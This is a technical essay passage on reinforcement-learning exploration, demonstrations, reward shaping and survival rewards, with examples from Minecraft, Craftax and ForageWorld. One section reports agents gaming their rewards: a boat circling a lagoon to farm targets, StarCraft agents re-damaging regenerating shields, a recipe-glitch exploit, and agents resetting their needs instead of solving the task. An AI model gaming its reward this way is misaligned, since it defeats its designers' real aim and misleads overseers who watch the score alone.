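*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Until it does, a policy-gradient method estimates that the gradient is zero, meaning that no change to the policy would raise the reward. The true gradient is tiny, so the estimate is almost correct in size, but it gives the algorithm no direction in which to change the policy.

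Another of their examples has only two states, and the policy has separate parameters for each, so no shared network can cause interference. The agent initially spends 20% of its time in one state. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls as low as one in ten million, and progress nearly stops.

Their remedy is a restart distribution: the designer chooses a range of states and how often training begins in each. When their algorithm stops, the learned policy falls short of the best one, in average reward per step, by at most

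ε/(1−γ) × max_s [d\*(s)/d(s)]

Here d\*(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in state s, and d(s) is the same share for the learned policy when it starts from the restart states. The number ε is small if no other policy would choose much better actions, on average, in the states the learner visits. The ratio is large if the best policy depends on states that the learner rarely visits.

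For a stone collector that mines 91% of the time and always starts at birth, the ratio reaches about 550 million at γ = 0.999 in the state just before the last bite of a meal. If its lives instead start equally often from every combination of 200 energy levels and five stages of a meal, the ratio cannot exceed about 5,500.

The formula does not include the number of states, but no practical set of starting points covers a world the size of Minecraft. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing starting points from prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go, and a recording of a good player contains that knowledge. They also warn that if the policy can't represent every behaviour, the version that does best from these starting points may do badly from the ordinary start.

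*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to reach useful states without placing the agent in them. An existing policy, the guide, acts for the first part of each episode, and the learner acts for the rest. Whenever their combined performance passes a threshold, the learner takes over earlier, until it plays the whole episode. If the learner worked backwards through the stone collector's meal in this way, it would need about 50 attempts to find all five actions, compared with 100,000 at random.

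Random exploration needs about 2^H attempts to open a combination lock with H steps. Uchendu and colleagues prove that with a suitable guide, the shortfall after T rounds of training is at most proportional to

C · H^(5/2) · S^(1/2) · A / T^(1/2)

for S states and A actions. If everything else stays the same, doubling the length of the task multiplies the training needed by 32. On the unguided lock, doubling the length squares the number of attempts.

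The proof covers a simplified version of the method, which trains one time step at a time from the end of the episode backwards. It also compares the method only with learners that explore without tracking their uncertainty. Algorithms that deliberately try uncertain actions can avoid needing an exponential amount of experience without a guide, but they rely on uncertainty estimates that are hard to obtain from a neural network that takes only images as input.

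The most important assumption concerns C, the largest ratio, over all states and time steps, of how often the best policy visits a state to how often the guide does. The guide may choose very poor actions, as long as it visits the states that the best policy visits. This is demanding for the stone collector, because the best policy is alive at step 850 of a 1,000-step episode, and surviving that long takes four meals. A guide that eats one time in ten when its energy runs low survives that long in 1 life out of 10,000, so C is at least 10,000. If the guide never eats, C is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

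In practice, a few demonstrations can be enough. Uchendu and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up any object from a table, and with 20 successful demonstrations their method succeeded 91% of the time. The same learning algorithm without a guide never succeeded, although it had the same demonstrations in its training data, and behavioural cloning succeeded 19% of the time. With 20,000 demonstrations, all of these methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. Handing over at a random moment worked almost as well as moving the handover gradually earlier, so the states where the learner took over probably mattered more than their order.

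### From 70,000 hours of video to a diamond pickaxe

Video PreTraining is the main historical test of demonstrations in an open-ended world. Baker and colleagues found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web and kept about 70,000 after filtering out other game modes and footage with overlays. The videos did not record which keys the players had pressed, so the team paid people to play while it recorded their keyboard and mouse input. It used 1,962 hours of this play to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That network labelled the 70,000 hours of video with actions, and a second network learned from the labelled video to predict the next action from past frames alone.

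Collecting a log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, so the chance of doing it with random actions is only (1/2)⁶⁰. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), a model trained to copy human play collected a log in 82% of hour-long episodes.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train agents from different starting policies to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes:

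| Starting policy | Penalty for leaving it | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Almost no reward; a few sticks from leaves, but never reliable logs |
| Copy of human play | Yes | Everything up to iron ore and furnaces, but not smelting |
| Copy of human play, trained further on early-game videos | Yes | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
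| Same as above | No | Only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

People with the same goal and time limit made an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The team ran each kind of training only once because of the cost, but the differences between the rows are probably too large to be due to chance.

The agent that began reinforcement learning from the plain copy of human play did not learn to smelt iron, even though the videos showed players using furnaces. Baker and colleagues think the copied policy was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials. A behaviour can therefore appear in the demonstrations and still be too rare in the copied policy for reinforcement learning to find it, and this could happen with eating.

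These results came from combining demonstrations with a reward for 15 items, none of them food. The reward ranged from 1/20 of a point for a plank to 8 points for the diamond pickaxe. The agent that started with random weights could earn the same rewards but got almost none of them, so splitting up the reward was not enough without demonstrations. The study did not test demonstrations with a reward for the diamond pickaxe alone.

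### The penalty for drifting away

Training on a new reward can also cause catastrophic forgetting. The skills most at risk are those that pay off late, because the agent can lose them before it has ever received a reward for them. Baker and colleagues countered this by adding a penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy π_pre:

ρ Σ_a π_pre(a|s) ln[π_pre(a|s)/π(a|s)]

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It grows without limit if the new policy π stops taking an action that the old one sometimes took. The weight ρ began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended near 0.027. The penalty replaced the usual entropy bonus. When the agent has no evidence about which action is best, the penalty pulls it towards what a human player would do, rather than towards uniform randomness as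 an entropy bonus would.

A one-step version of the stone collector shows roughly how strong this protection is. If mining earns 1, everything else earns 0 and ρ = 0.2, the best policy keeps every other action at one sixth of its original probability or more. At ρ = 0.027, that minimum falls to about 1/38. A meal needs five such actions, so even at ρ = 0.2 a meal could become up to 7,776 times rarer. The penalty slows the loss of a skill, but reward must still arrive eventually.

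Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The agent could still obtain the four items that its starting model could obtain, but it learned to obtain no others. The team used the best of five learning rates for this run, so a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the stall. More probably, the agent lost the ability to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to collect logs and craft planks.

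A poor value function can also cause forgetting. Uchendu and colleagues took a moderately good policy and continued training it with a new, untrained value function. The value function scored actions badly, so the agent forgot what it had learned and its performance fell. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes a simple precaution against this kind of instability in NetHack, which is to train only the value estimate for 500 million steps, with the rest of the network frozen, before fine-tuning begins.

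### A lost skill or a missing one

The Minecraft model that had only copied human play sometimes hunted and ate. The hoarding agent, which came from a later model in the same line, did not eat. It may have lost the skill during diamond training. If so, its failure to eat is not evidence that reinforcement learning cannot discover eating. Confirming the loss would require measuring how often the same network ate before and after diamond training.

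The diamond training gave the agent little reason to keep eating. No reward depended on food, and the ten-minute episodes usually ended long before hunger could matter. By the end of training, the penalty that protected human habits had fallen to about an eighth of its original weight. Cai and colleagues found that the diamond-trained model had lost most abilities not used in getting diamonds, which also supports the inference.

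However, the skill may have been weak to begin with. Baker and colleagues saw the hunting and eating in a network with 500 million parameters, while the network they trained to find diamonds had about half as many. When they taught the smaller network to follow written instructions, they could steer it to collect seeds, wood and dirt, but they could not get it to hunt.

A simple test would be to give each published model a nearly empty hunger bar and some bread, and count how often it eats. If the model that copied human play eats and the diamond-trained one doesn't, diamond training probably removed the habit. If neither eats, the demonstrations never supplied the habit in a usable form.

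The answer would affect how researchers should use the drift penalty, which preserves the habits of whichever policy they choose as the reference. In the iron-sword experiment, the Algoverse team tied each phase of training to the policy from the phase before. If diamond training had already removed eating, such a penalty could not bring it back. A penalty tied to the original policy, which was trained to imitate human play, would at least push the agent back toward eating.

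### Learning from recordings alone

The agent in the table above still needed about 1.4 million episodes in the game. Dreamer 4, by Hafner and colleagues, instead learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded play, without acting in the game during training.

Dreamer 4 first learns a world model, a network that predicts the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learns to copy the recorded actions and to predict rewards. Finally, reinforcement learning improves the policy on continuations of the game that the world model generates. Each continuation starts from a moment in the recordings, so the human players supply the kind of restart distribution that Kakade and Langford recommend. The agent can practise looking for diamonds from moments when a player already had an iron pickaxe, even if it can rarely make one itself.

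Hafner and colleagues measured what this practice added by comparing the policy before and after it, over 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game:

| Item obtained | Copying only | After imagined practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Seven episodes with a diamond are too few for a precise estimate, but the gains for iron are large. They show that an agent can outperform a copy of its demonstrators without collecting its own experience.

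The results reveal little about survival. The researchers trained the agent on 20 small tasks and, during the tests, steered it through a fixed list of them, from collecting ten logs to obtaining the first diamond. None of the tasks involved food. Successful episodes reached a diamond after about 21 minutes on average, before an uninjured player would need to eat.

The world model would also be poor at predicting the benefit of a meal. Its context covers 9.6 seconds of play, and the items in its imagined inventory sometimes change over time. An agent could see the hunger bar fill after a meal, but the benefit might come many minutes later, so the value function would have to connect the two. But its discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 17 seconds, the same as that of the agent's predecessor.

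Dreamer 4 also penalizes the agent for departing from its copied policy, but it reverses the order of the two distributions used by Baker and colleagues. This version mainly discourages actions that the demonstrators would not have taken, and it only slightly penalizes dropping actions that they rarely took. If the copied policy starts a meal with a probability of 1%, the penalty for giving up meals entirely is only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, before weighting. Under Baker and colleagues' version, it would be infinite. For a rare habit with a late reward, the order of the distributions could matter as much as the weight of the penalty.

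### Good behaviour from the wrong reward

Agents that learn from recordings sometimes stay alive even when their reward gives them no reason to. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed sets of recordings in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. In a hopping task like the one Pardo and colleagues used, agents trained on the wrong rewards often did better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and stayed upright for longer. In a few cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. The researchers trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and found the effect in many of the datasets.

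This happens because these algorithms are pessimistic about actions that nobody in the recordings took. An agent that can't try such actions out might overestimate them, so the algorithms assume they turn out badly. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the stated reward, right or wrong, while staying within the recorded states and actions over the long term. Recordings of the hopping robot end when it falls, so the agent avoids falling because that would take it outside the data.

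Suppose the stone collector learns from recordings of players, some of whom ate and some of whom starved, and every recorded step has a reward of zero. If the lowest possible reward is −1 per step and γ = 0.99, a fully pessimistic algorithm values anything outside the data at −100. With five steps of energy left, mining until the recording ends is worth −0.99⁵ × 100, or about −95. Eating one meal and then starving is worth about −13, because the recording then ends after 205 steps instead of five. The agent therefore learns to eat, even though neither mining nor eating was ever rewarded.

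This works only if a death looks like a recording that breaks off. If the data marked the death as a true ending with a value of zero, living and dying would be worth the same. Li and colleagues removed episode-ending transitions from the hopping data before training on the wrong rewards.

The effect also depends on recordings being longer when the player does well. Every recording of a simulated running robot lasted 1,000 steps, and agents trained on them with the wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policies that produced the recordings. If all the recordings of the stone collector stopped at step 150, pessimism would give it no reason to eat. The effect was also weaker when the recordings came from many different policies, because there were then many ways to stay within the data, only some of them good.

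The name "survival instinct" is slightly misleading. The agent learns to stay within its data, which keeps it alive only when people collected the data in a way that makes staying within it safe. It has not discovered that survival brings reward, since in these experiments survival often brought none. The result still matters for the claim that survival is unlearnable, because it shows that the choice of recordings can produce behavior that people usually expect the reward to produce. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no recordings to choose, because the agent gathers its own experience.

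### What recordings leave out

If the recorded players never ate, pessimism makes the agent avoid eating, because the algorithm assigns low value to actions outside the data. Behavioural cloning has a milder form of the same weakness, since it gives almost no probability to actions missing from the recordings. More training on the same recordings will not help in either case.

Models need a great deal of data to learn rare behaviour, even when the recordings include it. The models that Baker and colleagues trained to copy human play began to make crafting tables only with more than 5,000 hours of recordings, although nearly every player makes one. The choice of videos for extra training may also have affected how often the models sought food. The team trained one version on videos of the first minutes in a new world, when hunger is seldom a problem, and another on videos of people building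 a basic house. The house-building model hunted animals for food more often. The team continued with the early-game model because it eventually learned more of the route to diamonds in a preliminary comparison, but a researcher interested in survival might have chosen the house-building model.

A guide can also slow learning. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a maze in which the guide has learned to stand still. The learner gains no useful experience until it takes over, and it may learn more slowly than it would by exploring at random.

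Demonstrators also have their own aims and habits, which copying does not separate from their skill. Human players press nothing on 35% of frames, perhaps because they are waiting for something or have stepped away. Early versions of the Minecraft model trained to copy them often did nothing on more than 95% of frames, so Baker and colleagues deleted most of the idle frames from the training data.

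They could do that because they knew idleness was useless. A habit missing from the demonstrations is harder to notice. For example, the best players of a 150-step stone game never eat, so an agent that copied them perfectly would starve at step 200 of a longer game.

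## Decomposed rewards: milestones, shaping and built-in needs

A designer who has no recordings to copy can pay the agent for eating as well as for stones. There are several ways to do this:

- Milestone rewards, like those in Crafter, pay a fixed amount for completing a step. DreamerV3 also earned them on its way to a diamond.
- Potential-based shaping pays the agent for moving to a state that the designer considers more promising, and charges it for moving back.
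- A reward for bodily needs depends on how well fed, rested or healthy the agent is.

Rewards for reaching milestones or meeting built-in needs make eating or staying fed a goal in itself, whereas shaping can speed up learning without giving the agent a new goal.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Their answer uses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

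F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof adds up these extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first step contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel, and the same happens at every later state. If Φ is zero in the final state, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The same is true in a task that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started, every policy's return changes by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

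Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form changes the best policy in some environments.

It is easy to overlook the condition that the potential must be zero in the final state. Suppose Φ is half the stone collector's energy, and the agent has just enough energy for the five steps left before the time limit. If it eats now, it loses five stones and gains none. But if the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, finishing the episode with full energy is worth 0.99⁵ × 100, or about 95 points, so the agent earns more reward by eating.

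The theorem holds for any Φ, including unhelpful ones. Using −Φ, for example, would reverse the signs in F and penalise the agent for finishing a meal. The best policy would still be to eat, but the agent would probably take longer to find it.

### Shaping and the stone collector

With Φ equal to half the energy and γ = 0.99, an agent whose last bite of a meal raises its energy from 100 to 200 earns 0.99 × 100 − 50 = 49 points on that step. On all other steps it loses between 0.5 and 1.5 points as its energy falls, whether or not it mines.

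The shaping reward solves much of the credit assignment problem. With λ = 0.95 and a value function that ignores energy, it raises the estimated gain of starting a meal from −4.3 stones to about 28. The estimate exceeds the true gain of 17.2, but it now favours eating.

Shaping has this effect because it is equivalent to adding Φ to the value function. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) describe a similar result by Wiewiora, that shaping in Q-learning produces exactly the same updates as starting with different value estimates. They also prove that shaping leaves the expected update of a plain policy-gradient method unchanged and can make the updates noisier. Such a method scores actions by complete returns, so its estimate for a meal is already correct on average. Shaping helps the stone collector because its value function was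 wrong about energy.

Shaping based on energy alone does not make the first meal more likely, because the agent earns the 49 points only after all five actions. The potential must also rise with each step towards food.

If the designer adds 2 to Φ for each meal action the agent has completed in a row, the first action earns 1.98 points, compared with 1 for mining. An agent that mines 91% of the time tries that first action about twice in every life, and once it has learned it, it can find the second in the same way. An agent that stops partway through a meal loses the potential it has built up, so it gains nothing by starting meals and abandoning them.

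A fixed reward of 2 points per meal would lack this protection. The agent could get 2 points on every step by eating, twice the reward for mining, so the best policy would be never to mine.

### A different reward for a limited learner

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy for a given discount factor unchanged, so it cannot help an agent whose own objective favours starving. At γ = 0.8, for example, the stone collector values the five stones it can mine before it dies more than everything it could mine after a meal.

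A designer who cares about the number of stones over a whole episode should then change the reward. If each meal earns 5 points, then with five steps of energy left, eating is worth about 3.7 and mining about 3.4, so the agent eats. With more energy left, it does better by mining first and eating later. In a 1,000-step episode it collects 975 stones instead of 200, although it is no longer maximising stones.

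If the reward is below about 4.2 points, the agent still starves, and if it is above about 8.2, the agent eats all the time and mines nothing.

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) make the general argument in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguish the designer's aim from the reward the agent learns from, and define the best reward as

r\* = argmax_r J(Alg(r))

Here Alg(r) is the policy that a particular learning algorithm produces when trained on reward r, and J measures how well that policy achieves the designer's aim. If the algorithm always found the best policy for its reward, no reward would work better than the aim itself. But a real learner has limited time, memory and foresight, so a different reward may bring it closer to the aim.

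In Singh and colleagues' experiments, some behaviour helped the agent achieve its aim only indirectly, as eating does for the stone collector. In one grid world, only relieving hunger counted towards the aim, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. The researchers searched through many reward functions and found that agents did better when the reward also favoured not being thirsty. In another world, boxes contained food only in the second half of an agent's life. The best rewards there also favoured opening boxes, so agents already knew how to open them when the food appeared.

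This counts against rewarding only the final aim and expecting the rest to follow. It also means that the same reward can be good for one learner and bad for another. A reward of 5 points per meal helps the short-sighted stone collector, but a far-sighted one would learn to eat without it.

Gupta and colleagues automate part of the search with a method that trains an agent on a mixture of the designer's main reward and some auxiliary reward, checks the resulting behaviour against the main reward alone, and adjusts the mixture. It can reduce the weight of a harmful auxiliary reward to zero. It also favours mixtures that work with a low discount factor, because the agent can learn sooner from these whether an action was good. They point out that frequent reward is not enough for this. A penalty of 1 in every state except the goal arrives constantly but doesn't indicate where the goal is.

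### Paying for bodily needs

An animal gets no points for its meals, but it does feel hunger. In Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, the reward comes from changes inside the body. Each internal variable h_i, such as energy or temperature, has a set point h\*_i, the value that is best for the agent. The drive measures how far the body is from all its set points:

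d(H) = (Σ |h\*_i − h_i|^m)^{1/n}

The reward is the reduction in drive, d(H_t) − d(H_{t+1}). The agent therefore gets more reward for eating when it is hungrier, and a negative reward for eating beyond the set point. With m > n > 1, a strong need also makes relieving a different need less rewarding, so a very thirsty agent gains less from food.

For any discount factor between 0 and 1, maximising this reward is the same as minimising the discounted sum of future deviations. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent could go hungry all day without losing any reward if it ate just before the episode ended.

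An agent trained this way can learn to act before a need arises. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that learns to shiver when it hears a bell that precedes cold. Shivering early moves its temperature away from the set point for a while but reduces the total deviation. Eating before a long trip underground would involve the same kind of trade-off.

Homeostatic reward has almost the same form as potential-based shaping, but it lacks the discount factor γ. For the stone collector, let the drive be half the missing energy. The reward is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ equal to half the energy, which is the shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). At γ = 0.99 this extra term is worth up to 1 point per step, as much as a stone. When this reward is added to the reward for stones, the agent's best policy is to eat about every 50 steps instead of every 200. It then collects about 900 stones in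 a 1,000-step episode, compared with about 975 if it waits until the last moment to eat.

Yoshida (2016) derives a similar reward in *On Reward Function for Survival*. The aim is to maximise the probability of staying alive over many steps, which is the product of the chances of surviving each step. The logarithm of that product is a sum, so the reward for each step is the logarithm of the chance of surviving it.

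Yoshida tested this in a grid of nine cells with two objects, one that recharged the agent's battery and one that halved its chance of survival. The agent did not know these effects at first, but it learned to survive. The survival probability was highest at a battery level (E) of 60, and its logarithm was −(E − 60)²/1000, which depends on the squared distance from a set point, much like a drive.

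These rewards are never positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The derivation sums them over a fixed number of steps, but in a game that ends at death, an agent could avoid future negative rewards by dying immediately, as it could when the designer penalized it for every step.

### ForageWorld and Eden

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward based on the agent's needs in a larger world. Its environment, ForageWorld, is a modified version of Craftax with arenas of 96 by 96 cells. The agent sees only a 9 by 11 area at a time. Cows appear at fixed places and become scarce when the agent eats them, so it has to move on and come back later. Predators appear near the food.

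The reward at each step depends on four quantities: health, food, drink and energy. The formula is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The agent earns 0.5 when all four are above half. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the reward is positive only in that case, but their formula still gives 0.3 when one quantity is below half and 0.1 when two are.

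PPO agents with memory learned to survive for long periods in arenas they had never seen. They ate about once every 95 steps, drank about once every 29 and slept 26% of the time. At first they explored in widening loops, and later they returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred patches where they had eaten less and avoided those where they had met more predators. Agents without memory did much worse.

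These results show that standard reinforcement learning can produce elaborate survival behaviour without demonstrations. Keeping food above half brought reward directly, so eating was not an instrumental sub-goal. But the agents received no direct reward for exploring the arena or remembering a patch, and they learned to do both because it helped them stay fed.

A reward for survival can still arrive too late to be useful. *EDEN* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared three versions of the reward in a configurable survival game where the agent hunts pigs for meat, collects water from rivers and makes torches for the night. The dense reward scored every action according to the current situation. The sparse reward was given only for eating and drinking, and the very sparse one was a fixed penalty at the end of the episode. Chen and colleagues trained PPO on each version while varying how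 long an agent could live without doing anything.

When an idle agent lived for 100 steps, the three rewards led to similar lifetimes. At 150 steps the dense reward did better than the others, and at 300 the differences were large. Chen and colleagues show these results only as curves, so the exact gaps are unclear.

Discounting may explain part of the pattern. The final penalty is the same however long the agent lives, so dying later is better only because the penalty is discounted more. At γ = 0.99, living for 200 steps instead of 100 reduces the discounted penalty from 37% of its full size to 13%. Living for 400 instead of 300 reduces it only from 4.9% to 1.8%. An agent that starts with plenty of food therefore has little to gain from learning to find more.

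A misleading dense reward can also shorten agents' lives. When Chen and colleagues changed some of the values in the dense reward to make it misleading, lifetimes began to fall after a few episodes. Total reward fell only slightly, so anyone tracking reward alone could have missed that the agents were dying sooner.

### Collecting the bonus without the benefit

A designer rewards a sub-goal because it normally leads to the real aim, but an agent may find a way to collect the reward without getting any closer to that aim. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players get points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* describes how an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored 20% more on average than human players without finishing the race.

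Something similar happened in a combat task based on StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time, and the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the enemies. The Minecraft agent that exploited a recipe-book glitch likewise earned rewards for items without making a working tool.

Potential-based shaping prevents agents from gaining reward through loops of this kind. If Φ had been the total damage to the enemy's shields and health, the agents would have lost points whenever the shields recovered. A full cycle would have returned them to the same potential, with no net gain in points.

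Metoyer (2026) found that a limit on the total reward, which seems to offer similar protection, can fail in practice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* gives PPO agents a homeostatic reward in two small grid-world tasks. In the first, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It has three artificial needs that grow over time: seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. The agent earns reward by reducing its drive, which is the sum of the squared needs.

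Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero without meeting any of them. Agents solved the first task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In the second task, success fell from 20 runs out of 20 to none.

The reward did not favour this behaviour. The reductions in drive cancel in much the same way as the shaping terms, so no policy can earn more from them than the drive at the start of the episode, which was 0.75. The trained agents earned about 0.7, but on each of 200 sampled layouts of the first task, an agent could have earned at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and reaching the goal.

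The agents' choices stayed close to random, and they did not overuse the reset action. In two of the four versions of the first task, they used it less often than a random agent would. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. The easy relief seems to have removed most of the signal that would have led them to the door and the goal.

A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3. The satiation reward itself had been useful. In one version of the first task, 11 of 20 agents solved it with the task reward alone, and all 20 solved it when the needs were added and the agents could not reset them.

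But agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly, so the benefit probably came from the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door rather than from hunger-like urgency. When needs grew quickly, many agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, even without a reset action. This relieved one need while the other two stayed high, so it earned less reward than solving the task. The behavior disappeared in the first task when Metoyer turned off a routine rescaling of PPO's estimates. The learning algorithm can therefore make a sub-reward harmful even when the best policy for that reward is harmless.

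### Rewards and sub-goals from language models

Writing a separate reward for every useful skill would take a designer a long time in a world as large as Craftax. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) gives this job to a language model, which reads the game's source code and writes short programs that each define a skill. Each program contains a test for success and a list of conditions the agent must meet first. To make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a nearby table.

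If a condition is not met, the program passes control to another skill that can meet it. The agent earns reward for whichever skill is active, so it can practise a long task one step at a time. The language model writes and revises these programs, but the agent learns its own actions from scratch with PPO.

Bornemann and colleagues tested the system in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, after removing all mention of the 22 achievements from the material they gave the language model. They compared it with ELLM and OMNI, two earlier systems in which a language model proposes goals. After 100 million steps, its median success rate across the achievements was 94.8%, compared with 8.1% for ELLM and 15.8% for OMNI. The results for individual achievements are less one-sided:

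| Achievement | CODE-SHARP | ELLM | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron pickaxe | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Collect a diamond | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Eat a cow | 65.7% | 94.1% | 85.9% |
| Drink | 60.5% | 89.2% | 0.4% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 0.0% | 85.0% | 0.3% |
| Eat a home-grown plant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The agent was excellent at making tools but worse than ELLM's at eating, drinking and sleeping. It scored zero for waking up, which even Hafner's random agent usually managed. However, Bornemann and colleagues tested each achievement by selecting the most similar skill in the agent's collection, so the zero may mean that no suitable skill existed.

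The structure of the programs may explain this pattern. An agent can't make an iron pickaxe without iron, so the chain of skills always includes mining. But it can make one while hungry, so the chain includes eating only if the language model adds a condition about food.

In a longer experiment on the full version of Craftax, Bornemann and colleagues kept the agent's health above a minimum so that episodes would not end early. The agent learned many difficult skills, but it no longer had to keep itself alive to use them. When a language model then wrote plans that combined these skills, the first step of one plan was to fill up on water and food.

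*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) keeps the game's own reward and uses a language model to direct exploration. In its system, SGRL, the language model writes a program that uses a description of the current situation to choose goals and rank them by priority. The policy receives these goals as part of its input. The language model also lists the actions that could help with each goal, and SGRL blocks the others. This restriction is strictest 40% of the way through training and is gone by 80%.

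Blocking actions helps when an agent is very unlikely to try the right sequence, a problem that rewards alone don't solve. Suppose a hungry stone collector mines 91% of the time, and the chance that its next five actions complete a meal is 1 in 10 billion. If the system allows only the five different actions that make up a meal, and the collector chooses among them with equal probability, that chance rises to 1 in 3,125.

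After 5 million steps in Craftax-Classic, SGRL scored 33.8% on a measure that averages success across the 22 achievements and gives extra weight to rare ones. Ordinary PPO scored 24.8%, ELLM 28.4% and human experts 50.5%. The gain in total reward was smaller, from 11.9 to 13.0. SGRL ran at about 1,850 steps per second, compared with 13,530 for PPO, so PPO could have trained on about seven times as many steps in the same time.

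SGRL reached 43.9% by 10 million steps. It scored 40.0% without blocked actions and 35.3% without priorities, so prioritizing goals contributed more than blocking actions. Qi and colleagues do not test whether the agent would have learned to eat without the game's own reward for eating.

### Who supplies the knowledge

All these methods reduce what the agent has to discover for itself, but someone or something else has to provide the missing knowledge:

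| Method | Knowledge it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping by energy | Energy is valuable | The designer |
| Shaping by steps of a meal | How to eat | The designer |
| Homeostatic reward | Which needs matter and their best levels | The designer |
| Dense reward in Eden | Which actions are good in each situation | The designer |
| Search over reward functions | The final aim and a range of rewards to try | The designer, then many training runs |
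| CODE-SHARP | Useful skills and what each requires | The source code and a language model |
| SGRL | Which goals matter and which actions serve them | The prompts and a language model |

The amount of knowledge that designers supply varies a great deal. ForageWorld's designers specified what the agent needed but left it to find out where the food was and when to return. Eden's designers supplied more, even in the versions with sparse rewards, because they also simplified the actions. The move action took the agent towards a pig whenever one was in view, and the consume action chose between meat and water according to the agent's needs. An agent that survives in Eden has therefore had help finding food as well as valuing it.

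The search over reward functions comes closest to discovering the value of a sub-goal that the designer didn't specify. In the world with hunger and thirst, the designer's objective depended only on hunger, and the search found that rewarding relief from thirst helped. But it compared many agents, each trained on a different reward, so no individual agent had to discover this. The designer also had to include thirst among the things a reward could depend on.

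SGRL's prompts include the fact that players must find food, water and a place to sleep, and instruct the language model to write a program that assesses survival needs. The agent still has to learn how to meet those needs, but it doesn't have to discover that they matter. Success with such a system is therefore good evidence that decomposed goals help, but weak evidence about whether an agent could decompose the goals on its own.

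The failed iron-sword curriculum suggests that even correct knowledge may not be enough. A language model's knowledge can also be wrong. When Bornemann and colleagues repeated their Craftax-Classic experiment without giving the model the source code, the model relied on Minecraft's crafting recipes, which differ from those in Craftax. It never wrote a working skill for making iron tools or mining diamonds.

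## Survival learned without demonstrations

The Algoverse team claimed that item rewards cannot teach survival without demonstrations or decomposed rewards. Several agents have learned to stay alive without copying anyone, and each is a possible counterexample. But many of them earned points for eating, health or being alive, so the strength of each counterexample depends on the agent's reward.

### Diamonds without human data

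In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained the model-based agent DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft. They trained ten agents from random weights, without human demonstrations or a curriculum. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, about 58 days of continuous play, and all ten found at least one diamond. PPO and two other standard algorithms found none. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

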